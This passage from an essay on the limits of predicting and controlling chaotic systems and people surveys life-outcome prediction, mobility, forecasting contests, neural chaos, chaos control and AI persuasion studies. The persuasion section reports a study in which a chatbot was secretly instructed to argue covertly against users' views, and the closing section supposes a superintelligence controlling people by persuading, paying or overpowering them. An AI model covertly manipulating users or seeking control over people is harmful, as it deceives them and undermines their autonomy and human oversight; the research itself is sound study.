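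The limits are most serious for predictors that face others of similar ability. An essay from the Foresight Institute describes two identical chess computers. Each looks one move further ahead than the other could on the previous turn, so neither can be certain what the other will do. The essay concludes that in a world with many superintelligences, none could predict any detail over which they compete. This is too strong, because a chess player can sometimes see a forced win many moves ahead. But a machine that could predict people well might still be unable to predict another machine like itself.

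## How well people's behaviour has been predicted

Nobody has proved that people are unpredictable in general. The proofs about predictors apply to people who learn of a forecast and set out to defeat it, and most people never see forecasts about themselves. In practice, forecasters' accuracy has ranged from barely better than guessing to about 90%, depending mostly on what they try to predict.

### The course of a life

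Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran a contest to see how well anyone could predict what happens to families. They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Its researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and later the children themselves, and by the time the children were nine they had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. In the contest, called the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", the family's material hardship, and whether the family had suffered an eviction or the main carer had lost a job or joined a training scheme. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had not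 seen, using

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the true outcome, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average among the families used for training. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who predicts the average for every family scores 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from always guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means 2.5 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, from age nine.

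The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to what actually happened. They were also wrong about the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or very low grades. This suggests that the data limited the predictions more than the teams' skill did.

To check whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, from honours courses to whether the home was dark inside. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, though some were much more so than others. Even for the most predictable ones, this procedure was typically little better than a very simple one. They used standard methods and only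 2,121 families, half of the sample, so newer methods or much larger datasets might do better.

An attempt with far more data had a more encouraging result. In 2024 Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues trained a model on Danish national records of the jobs, incomes and health of about six million people. It predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and was right about 78 per cent of the time in a test group in which half had died. In the population as a whole, far fewer than half of people that age die within four years. If 3 in 100 did, and the model were right 78 per cent of the time both for those who died and for those who survived, only about one in ten of its predictions of death would be correct.

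Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues returned to 40 of the Fragile Families to find out why the forecasts had failed. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), divides the average squared error into two parts. *Learning error* is the gap between the prediction and the true average for people with the same data, and better methods or more cases can reduce it. *Irreducible error* is the spread of outcomes among people with the same data.

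Two of the children, whom they call Bella and Charles, illustrate the second part. Bella had a settled childhood, but her father died after the last survey used for the forecasts, and she later dropped out of school. The best model predicted an average grade of 3.15 for Charles, on a scale from 1 to 4. He got 1.75 because that term he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. When his mother found out, she moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

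Irreducible error is error that a forecaster cannot remove with the data available. It need not involve objective chance, any more than the position of the hands on the clock in the locked drawer does. Somebody who checked on Charles every month would have forecast his grades better than somebody who had to predict them when he was nine. But a forecast made six years ahead would have had to include a death in one family and a change of desk in another. Lundberg and colleagues did not find any short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

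People's behaviour can become easier to predict as their lives become more stable. The 2025 review *Predictability of Complex Systems* reports that errors in predicting scientists' careers were substantially larger for junior scientists than for senior ones.

### Daily movements

People's routines are much easier to predict. In 2010 Chaoming Song, Zehui Qu, Nicholas Blumm and Albert-László Barabási published *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, the source of a widely repeated figure of 93 per cent. They studied three months of call records from 50,000 mobile phone users, which showed the mast that handled each call and so roughly where the caller was.

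From each person's record they estimated the *entropy*, *S*. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that somebody who knows all the person's past locations would need to ask, on average, to find out where they are in the next hour. If a person were equally likely to be at any of 64 places, the answer would be six. For a typical user it was about 0.8. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into Π, the highest share of hours that any method could get right:

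*S* = −Π log₂Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of places the person visits. With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, Π is about 0.93.

The figure is therefore an estimated ceiling on accuracy, not a success rate that anyone achieved. Simply guessing that a person was where they usually were at that hour of the week was right about 70 per cent of the time. The estimate needed some extrapolation because a typical user's location was missing for about 70 per cent of the hours. But real methods can get close to such a ceiling. In 2013 Xin Lu and colleagues estimated a limit of 88 per cent for phone users in Ivory Coast, and a model based on each person's last few locations reached 87 per cent for one class of movements.

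Much of this success comes from people staying where they are. A forecaster who says "still at home" every hour through the night will be right nearly every time. Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard removed this effect in 2017 by asking only where people would go next when they moved. Using location data from 604 people in Copenhagen, they estimated that such predictions could be right at most 71 per cent of the time.

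The ceiling also applies only to forecasts based solely on where the person has been. A forecaster who could read the person's calendar might exceed it. The calculation assumes that habits stay the same, so the ceiling may not hold in a week when someone moves house or flees a flood.

### Hits

When people copy one another, even the average behaviour of a crowd can be hard to predict. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with an experiment called Music Lab. They built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

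Different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. The most popular songs in the group without counts rarely did badly in the worlds and the least popular rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish at almost any rank. In a second version of the experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which strengthened the influence of earlier visitors and made success more unequal and harder to predict.

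Music Lab is unusually good evidence because it repeated the same process eight times, which is normally impossible. It shows that knowing the songs and the general taste of the audience is not enough to predict the winner. A forecaster might still have predicted the winner in each world by knowing exactly who would arrive, in what order and with what tastes, but no record company has such data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the outcome was a matter of objective chance. Outside the laboratory, Travis Martin and colleagues, including Watts, found in 2016 that their best models explained less than half of the variation in how widely posts spread on Twitter, even with a great deal of information about each post and its author.

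### Choices in the laboratory

People's choices are easier to predict in experiments where they pick from a few options without seeing what others chose. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The tasks included gambles, memory tests and games of learning by trial and error, all written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than older psychological models did in almost every experiment, even though each older model was designed for a particular kind of task. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64 per cent for the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for the older models.

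Forecasts of people's choices can't be expected to be right 100 per cent of the time, because people given the same choice twice don't always answer the same way. In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people to choose between 100 pairs of gambles on two occasions, and the answers differed about a quarter of the time. If a person picks their favourite in each pair with probability *p*, independently on each occasion, the chance of a different answer is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which equals a quarter when *p* is about 0.85. A forecaster who knew everything about that person's preferences, but nothing about their state of mind on the day, would then be right about 85 per cent of the time.

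Critics of Centaur mostly dispute that it is a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall a string of 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always give the same letter. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, and it still did better than the older models on some tasks. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of answers instead of on what the task requires. This matters more for predicting what people would do in a new situation, where those patterns may be missing, than for predicting the results of familiar experiments.

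Patterns in people's past choices can help predict their next ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order and tried to guess the next key. It only checked which key had usually followed the last few presses. Aaronson (2013) recalls in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that it was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, at least four seconds in advance, with about 60 per cent accuracy. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Soon's team left long gaps between presses to weaken any pattern. Aaronson suggests testing scans directly against programs that see only the earlier presses.

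### World events

Forecasting contests usually ask about events that many people bring about together, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The forecasting website Metaculus runs this seasonal contest, which is open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places, according to the news agency AFP. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes such systems, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). By 20 August, with the contest still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places.

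Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and by 20.03 points a year before that. For a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the true answer a probability about 22 per cent higher than the other side did, for instance 61 per cent instead of 50. A lead of 0.26 points means a probability about a quarter of one per cent higher. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

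The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters can see the market price. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous Dominus calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. A tie on these questions is weak evidence of equal skill, because anyone can match the price by copying it. The Metaculus results support the same conclusion and are less affected by this problem.

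The tie between AI bots and the best human forecasters in 2026 doesn't show how predictable the world is. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise has achieved nothing, so a score means little unless we know how hard the questions were, and contests can only rank forecasters against one another. The professionals and the bots might both be close to the best possible forecast, or both far below it. If the bots become much more accurate than the professionals in the next few years, the professionals cannot have been near the limit in 2026. If the bots stop improving, the reason could be a real limit or just that everyone is reading the same news.

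The contests also cover a narrow range of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander asks how far the bots' success will carry over to conditional questions, such as how an election victory for one party would change the chance of a stock market crash. People need conditional forecasts to choose between actions, but these forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions comes true.

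### Chaos in neurons

All these forecasters used surveys, phone records or news. A superintelligence might instead scan a person's brain, simulate it faster than real time, and see what the simulated person does. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, who made the pinball calculation, and Aysja Johnson collected evidence that chaos would prevent this. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically.

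In the 1980s, Kazuyuki Aihara and colleagues applied regular pulses of current to the giant nerve fibre of a squid and, at some settings, recorded chaotic responses. But single neurons are not always chaotic. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly gave the same current to neurons in slices of rat brain. When the current fluctuated as natural input does, the neurons fired at the same moments each time, to within a thousandth of a second, but when it was constant, their timing increasingly differed between repeats. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Recordings from the scalp are unpredictable, but it is hard to tell whether chaos or ordinary noise is responsible.

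A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), goes further and concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original's behaviour within about a second. It bases this on an estimate that the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, is typically less than a second.

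A prediction can last longer than one Lyapunov time if its starting error is small enough. A copy of a brain accurate to one part in a billion would have about 21 Lyapunov times before its errors became large, or four seconds if each lasted a fifth of a second. But heat constantly disturbs the molecules in a neuron, which adds new errors much larger than one part in a billion. A reasonable guess is that the exact pattern of firing could be predicted for about a second wherever the brain is chaotic.

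Small disturbances in the brain probably affect what a person does much less than they affect exactly when neurons fire. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated from the brains of living rats that one extra firing of a single neuron causes about 28 extra firings among the neurons it connects to. They argued that such disturbances make the brain too noisy for the exact timing of most firings to carry information. The cortex probably relies mainly on rates of firing, which are much more stable.

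A choice can be stable even if the neural firing that produces it never repeats. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a person picks tea or coffee according to which of two groups of 1,000 neurons fires more often in one second, and that each neuron fires at random moments.

- If the tea neurons average 11 firings each and the coffee neurons 10, tea leads by 1,000 firings on average. The typical random variation in that lead is only about 145, so the person picks tea practically every time.
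- If the averages are 10.05 and 10, the expected lead is 50 and the random variation about 142. The person picks tea only about 64 per cent of the time.

Real neurons influence one another, so the random variation would not average out quite as well. But the example fits ordinary experience, in which firm preferences are easier to predict than close decisions. A simulation of a brain could predict the choice of tea correctly even if it predicted every individual firing incorrectly. For close decisions, someone could run the simulation a thousand times with slightly different noise and count the results, as weather forecasters do with an ensemble.

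AI Impacts accepts that behaviour can be predictable when it depends on stable statistics, but adds that those statistics may change unpredictably. This is most plausible over long periods. If a person took one of two equally attractive jobs and a copy of that person took the other, they would meet different people and form different habits, and the copy would soon be a poor guide to anything but the original's lasting traits. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected to its separate suggestion that some human abilities may depend on chaos. The reader argued that because people can reliably travel to the moon, the brain must work in some orderly way that makes this possible, and that a random number generator could do anything useful that chaos does.

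### Quantum states that cannot be copied

Aaronson asks whether physics might forbid an adequate copy altogether. His starting point is the *no-cloning theorem*, which says that no machine can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The proof takes one step. Suppose a machine correctly copies the states |0⟩ and |1⟩. Because quantum mechanics is linear, it must turn the combination *α*|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩ into

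*α*|0⟩|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩|1⟩.

Two separate copies would be (*α*|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩)(*α*|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩), which also contains the terms |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩. The machine therefore fails unless *α* or *β* is zero. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement reveals only a little about it and destroys the rest.

Whether the no-cloning theorem, which rules out perfect copies of unknown quantum states, limits the prediction of people depends on how the brain is built. Aaronson asks if the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning a set of large-scale features, such as the strengths of connections between neurons, that contain everything relevant to memory and thought. If it does, a machine could copy those features without harming the person and treat everything smaller as random noise with known probabilities. It could then give accurate odds for what the person would do, as physicists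 can for the decay of a radium atom, but not certainty. If the brain has no such layer, a copy would either leave out something that affects behaviour or violate the theorem.

In the second case even the odds might be impossible to know. Aaronson calls this *Knightian* uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk. He proposes that some quantum states reaching the brain, which he calls "freebits", might have been undisturbed since the beginning of the universe, so that nobody could know their probabilities. Chaos could amplify a freebit until it determined whether a channel in a neuron's membrane opened, and then whether the neuron fired. Aaronson remains sceptical of the idea and presents it as one that science could refute.

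For a microscopic event to stop a machine from predicting a person's decision, its effect on the brain must arrive quickly enough to matter. Aaronson thinks ten seconds would be acceptable and a year would not. The event must also have no other visible effects, because a machine could measure those instead. Finally, the quantum states involved must not come from an ordinary object that a machine could have examined beforehand. If all the relevant light came from a laser in the next room, for example, the machine could study the laser and calculate the odds. This last condition is the hardest to meet, since most of what reaches a brain comes from sources like the Sun, whose physics is well understood. The faint radiation left over from the early universe is a possible exception, but Aaronson doubts that it could be the whole explanation, because a person deep in a mine would receive none of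 it.

A more direct test would be to predict a particular person's choices. The forecaster could keep each prediction in a sealed envelope until the person had acted, so that the person could not defy it. Aaronson insists that the accuracy matters, because everyone is somewhat predictable, and the predictions should be compared with what the person's grandmother could have guessed. If a machine predicted people as accurately as astronomers predict comets, the freebit idea would be refuted. Failure alone would not confirm the idea, since poor scans or ordinary chaos could also be the cause. Even if freebits exist, many choices would still be predictable. A tiny nudge to one neuron could tip a close decision, but it would rarely change a settled habit such as drinking tea every morning.

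## Control without full prediction

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting when somebody will open a window. It measures the temperature, turns the heating up or down, and measures again. This is *feedback*, and expert pinball players also use it to keep the ball within reach of the flippers. A controller doesn't have to foresee disturbances if it can detect and correct each one in time, so feedback can hold some chaotic systems steady for much longer than anyone could have predicted their behavior.

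### Correcting errors before they grow

The rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 makes a simple example. With an adjustable constant *c*, it is

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ² − *c*, where *c* = 1.9.

Without intervention, the sequence jumps chaotically between −1.9 and 1.71. One value in that range, *x*\* = (1 − √8.6)/2 ≈ −0.966, is a *fixed point*, meaning that the next value is the same. This point is unstable. If *x* differs from *x*\* by a small amount *d*, the next value differs from *x*\* by 2*x*\**d* + *d*². Since *d*² is tiny and 2*x*\* is about −1.93, the difference changes sign and nearly doubles at each step.

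Suppose a controller measures *x* at every step to within 0.001 and can adjust *c* slightly before the next step. Once *x* comes close to *x*\*, the controller changes *c* by

Δ*c* = 2*x*\* × (measured difference).

Because the rule subtracts *c*, this cancels the term 2*x*\**d*, leaving only *d*² and the effect of the measurement error, which is at most 1.93 × 0.001. The difference therefore stays below about 0.002 while the controller is working, and *c* never has to change by more than about 0.006, or 0.3 per cent. Dubé and Després give the general formula in *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (1999), which divides the system's sensitivity to its present state by its sensitivity to the adjustable quantity.

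A forecast from the same data soon fails because its error grows from 0.001 to about 0.7 after ten steps and 2.7 after twelve, which is most of the range. The controller's measurements are no more accurate, but it takes a new one at each step, so no error has time to grow. This works whether the errors come from objective chance or a poor instrument, provided they stay small.

The controller doesn't need a very accurate model either. With any multiplier between −0.93 and −2.93 in place of −1.93, small differences would still shrink, although measurement errors would have more effect. The junior apprentice's forecasts of the fish in the pond failed because his law was very slightly wrong, but a controller can succeed with a much cruder law near a fixed point because it uses the law for only one step at a time.

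Speed matters more, because if the latest measurement is already some steps old, the controller has to calculate what has happened since, and the error grows over those steps. With a delay of one step it can still hold *x* to within 0.004, with five steps only to within about 0.05, and with ten steps it loses control. The controller must therefore be able to predict the system for at least as long as it takes to respond. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with systems that move too fast for ordinary feedback by calculating each correction one or more cycles before it was due.

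### Controlling chaos in the laboratory

In about 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann expected people to learn to control unstable processes. Dubé and Després recount that the physicist Freeman Dyson called this expectation a mistake in his 1985 lectures. Dyson thought small pushes would only turn one chaotic motion into another. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how small pushes could make chaotic motion regular.

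Their method relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many *unstable periodic orbits*, cycles that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The fixed point *x*\* is the simplest kind, a cycle of one step. The method has four stages:

1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of its cycles. This requires only measurements, not the equations of motion.
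2. Choose the most useful cycle. Measure how quickly the system leaves it and how the cycle shifts when some adjustable quantity, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the cycle by itself.
4. Correct it slightly each time it comes round.

In systems with more variables, the motion near a cycle usually approaches it in some directions and leaves it in others. Similarly, a ball on a saddle rolls towards the middle from the front or back but falls off at the sides. The correction only has to stop the ball from moving sideways, and the ball then rolls to the middle on its own.

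The wait in the third stage can be long. If the controller in the example may change *c* by at most 0.02, it can act only when *x* is within about 0.01 of *x*\*. If the values of *x* were spread evenly over the whole range, *x* would enter this window about once in 175 steps. Halving the largest permitted change would double the average wait. Noise can also knock the system out of its cycle. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, the system then wandered chaotically until it came close enough for the controller to regain control. Weaker noise made such escapes rarer.

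Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues review the laboratory tests in *The control of chaos* (2000). The first was in 1990, when William Ditto and colleagues used a thin metal ribbon whose stiffness depends on the surrounding magnetic field. An oscillating field made the ribbon bend back and forth chaotically. By making small changes to the field, they held the ribbon in a regular cycle for more than 200,000 oscillations, or about 64 hours. Other experimenters controlled electrical circuits, lasers, a chemical reaction and a double pendulum. In rabbit heart muscle, experimenters could trigger a beat early but not delay one, and they still produced a regular pattern.

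One of these experiments used a ring-shaped tube of fluid, heated from below, whose motion approximately follows Lorenz's three equations. Without control, the flow reversed direction at irregular times. Jonathan Singer and Haim Bau used a controller that measured a temperature difference in the fluid and adjusted the heater in proportion, which stopped the chaotic swings. This method did not require a long-range forecast of the flow's direction, which would have been impossible to make.

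These systems were small, and a few variables described most of them well. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues considered controlling patterns spread over a large space, such as turbulence, an open problem. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (2019) simulated a more modest approach, which left the flow chaotic and intervened only when a scheme predicted an extreme event.

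### Steering with small pushes

Ott and colleagues noted that chaos can be an advantage for control. A large change in a stable system requires a large push, but in a chaotic system the effect of a small push grows exponentially, just as an error does. In 1992, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues showed in an experiment that they could use this growth to bring a system quickly from any starting state to any chosen state within its reach, instead of waiting for it to arrive by itself (*Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*).

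Using this growth to steer requires accurate measurements. In the example, raising *c* by 0.001 at one step typically changes *x* by about 1 some 13 steps later. But an error of 0.001 in measuring *x* grows just as much in that time, so the controller could not predict where the push would take the system. If the push were a hundred times larger than the measurement error, the controller could aim to within about a hundredth of the distance the push moves the system. Less accurate measurements would be enough if the controller corrected the course along the way. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader called chaotic systems "steerable", and another replied that this holds only with continual intervention. Both are right, since a controller that can no longer measure and adjust a chaotic system soon loses control of it.

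Spaceflight suits this kind of steering because gravity is well understood, instruments can measure a spacecraft's path precisely, and little besides gravity disturbs it. The American probe ISEE-3, launched in 1978, studied the solar wind from an orbit around the point called L1, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun. This orbit is unstable, so controllers had to correct it regularly. According to NASA's Planetary Data System, they kept the probe there for four years. In June 1982 they began a series of 15 small burns that used the instability to send it elsewhere. According to HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner*, the probe made 37 manoeuvres and passed the Moon five times, once within 120 kilometres of the surface, before leaving for the comet, which it reached in September 1985.

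David Darling's *International Cometary Explorer* calls this the first use of chaotic control to steer a spacecraft, and says the probe had very little fuel left. Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015) reports that it still had 75 per cent of its original 91 kilograms of fuel. If that is right, the mission shows that chaos reduced the fuel needed for the journey, but not that the probe could have made it with an almost empty tank.

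The mathematician Edward Belbruno designed similar routes to the Moon. The usual route ends with a rocket burn to slow the spacecraft down, which Belbruno calls "a fuel hog" in Foust's *From chaos, a new order*. On Belbruno's routes, the gravity of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon does most of the slowing. Tucker (2005), in *The Chaos of Celestial Physics and Astrodynamics*, reports that by 1990 Belbruno had spent five years failing to interest NASA in them. The following year the Japanese probe Hiten reached the Moon on such a route, taking months instead of days. These flights are evidence that sensitivity can save fuel, but they depended on good predictions as well as corrections.

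### Steering simulated weather

In September 1961 an American aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther to try to weaken it, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds. A research programme called Project Stormfury continued such tests for about twenty years without establishing a reliable effect. Hurricanes strengthen and weaken naturally, and nobody can run the same storm again without the silver iodide, so it is hard to tell whether the treatment caused a change.

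In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed a way to study weather control with computer simulations. One simulation represents the real weather, and the controller must choose small changes to it using only measurements that contain errors. This avoids a flaw in earlier studies, which compared a storm with and without an intervention as if forecasters could predict both perfectly. Miyoshi and Sun tested the method on Lorenz's three equations, where small pushes kept the solution on one of its two loops.

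In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues applied the idea to a realistic model of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three simulated days, their controller estimated the storm's state, ran 100 slightly different forecasts one hour ahead, and used them to find where removing water vapour near the sea surface would raise the pressure at the centre. A higher central pressure usually means weaker winds. The target was a rise from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The researchers tried six settings, which ranged from changes across almost the whole area around the centre to changes at only a few places. All but the most restricted weakened the storm.

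The most effective places to remove vapour were about 250 kilometres from the centre, and the area treated in any one hour could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the sea. But Sawada and colleagues still had to remove enough vapour to match a 25 to 50 per cent cut in evaporation at those places, and they don't claim that anyone could do this at sea.

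The simulation also made the task easier by giving the controller precise measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 kilometres and the same model that produced the "real" storm. Hourly corrections would reduce the harm from a less accurate model, but the experiment did not test by how much. The experiment is good evidence that hourly feedback could weaken a storm if people had the means to intervene, but it gives little reason to think they will have those means.

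A Japanese research programme aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) replaces slow physics-based models with an AI weather model and looks for changes to the starting state that would alter the model's rainfall forecast. Testing many possible interventions this way takes much less computation. But several AI weather models have failed to reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, so a small change that works in such a model may have a different effect in the atmosphere. Researchers would need to use physics-based simulations to check any plan found this way.

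Outdoor work in 2026 was less ambitious. *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (2026) describes a field demonstration that used satellite and radar data to guide cloud seeding as the weather developed. These data provide the fast measurements that feedback needs, but the demonstration is still far from steering a storm, which would also require an intervention strong enough to have a reliable effect.

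### Opponents who choose at random

A storm does not try to avoid control, but a person may. The game of *matching pennies* shows how well randomness can protect someone from a predictor. Alice secretly places a coin heads or tails up, and the predictor guesses which. If the guess is right Alice pays £1, and if it is wrong she receives £1. Suppose Alice chooses heads with probability *q* and the predictor guesses heads with probability *p*. The predictor is right with probability

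*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If *q* is one half, this equals one half whatever *p* is. Even a predictor that knows Alice's whole history and has a perfect model of her brain wins no more than half the time. She is protected as long as nothing the predictor knows reveals how the coin will land. An ordinary toss may not be random enough if a machine can measure the launch, but random bits from a Bell test would work if Alice kept them secret until the predictor had guessed.

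People who try to be random without such help do worse. Alice would lose an average of 40p a round against a predictor as accurate as Aaronson's key-guessing program, which was right about 70 per cent of the time.

This protection only stops the predictor from gaining by guessing well. Alice can still lose if the stakes favour the predictor. Suppose she must pay £3 instead of £1 when the predictor correctly guesses heads. If she tosses a fair coin, the predictor can always guess heads and win an average of £1 a round. Her best strategy is to choose heads only one third of the time, and she still loses an average of 33p a round. Someone who can set the stakes can therefore profit from Alice without predicting any of her choices.

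Randomness is also useful only when a person has more than one acceptable option. A patient who needs an operation would be foolish to let a coin decide whether to have it. Nor does randomness help against an opponent who can see a choice and react to it quickly enough that they don't have to predict it. In 2012 Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins every game of rock, paper, scissors. The robot uses a camera to recognise the shape of the person's hand as it forms, and makes the winning shape a few hundredths of a second later.

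### Influence over people

In most real attempts at influence, the target is neither choosing at random nor trying to defeat a predictor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had cash incentives and time to prepare. They moved opinion 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

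The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

In another of the researchers' experiments, persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p, and an AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

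These are large effects for short conversations, but they are averages. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. So the AI still failed to win over about half of the policy's opponents. Most of its effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

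People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation with someone who turned out to want to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to study covert persuasion during ordinary use. For some participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on a broader measure of opinion was small but detectable. Other participants used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

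The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy, 40 per cent of its users never saw it mention basic income. Those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The covert chatbot's users also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. They also deliberately restrained the covert chatbot, so a company willing to risk discovery might achieve more.

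A shift of 21 points gives a persuader much more power over a crowd than over one person. It means the open conversation changed, on balance, about one answer in five. On the broader measure, the average shift was 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, then about 60 per cent of the time, instead of 50, a randomly chosen person who had the conversation would be further towards the chatbot's side than a randomly chosen person who did not. Nobody could rely on that to make a particular official sign a particular document. But among a million voters, even a real shift of 1 point would add 10,000 votes to the persuader's side, and the persuader would not need to know who cast them.

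Neither study tested persuasion with feedback over a long period. An AI that spoke openly with the same person every week, checked what had changed and adapted its next argument might stop the effect from fading, or the person might grow tired of it. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects. Outside an experiment, such an AI would also have to compete with friends, newspapers and other AI systems, which can notice a change in someone's views and argue against it.

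## Arguments from physics about the power of a superintelligence

Writers have used physics to argue both that a superintelligence could do almost anything and that it could do little more than people can. Many of these arguments conflate three claims: that a machine could *predict everything*, like Laplace's demon; that it could *outperform people* at tasks that matter; and that it could *control people*, which it might do by persuading, paying or overpowering them. A machine need not be cleverer than people to control them, just as a prison guard need not be cleverer than the prisoners. Chess programs beat every human player without knowing what their opponents will do, so a proof that nothing can predict everything doesn't settle whether a machine could outperform or control people.

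### A random universe

In a 2019 article for The Conversation, the computer scientist Mauro Vallati described two opposite arguments without fully accepting either. One starts from quantum randomness:

1. Solving problems requires planning, and planning requires predicting the future.
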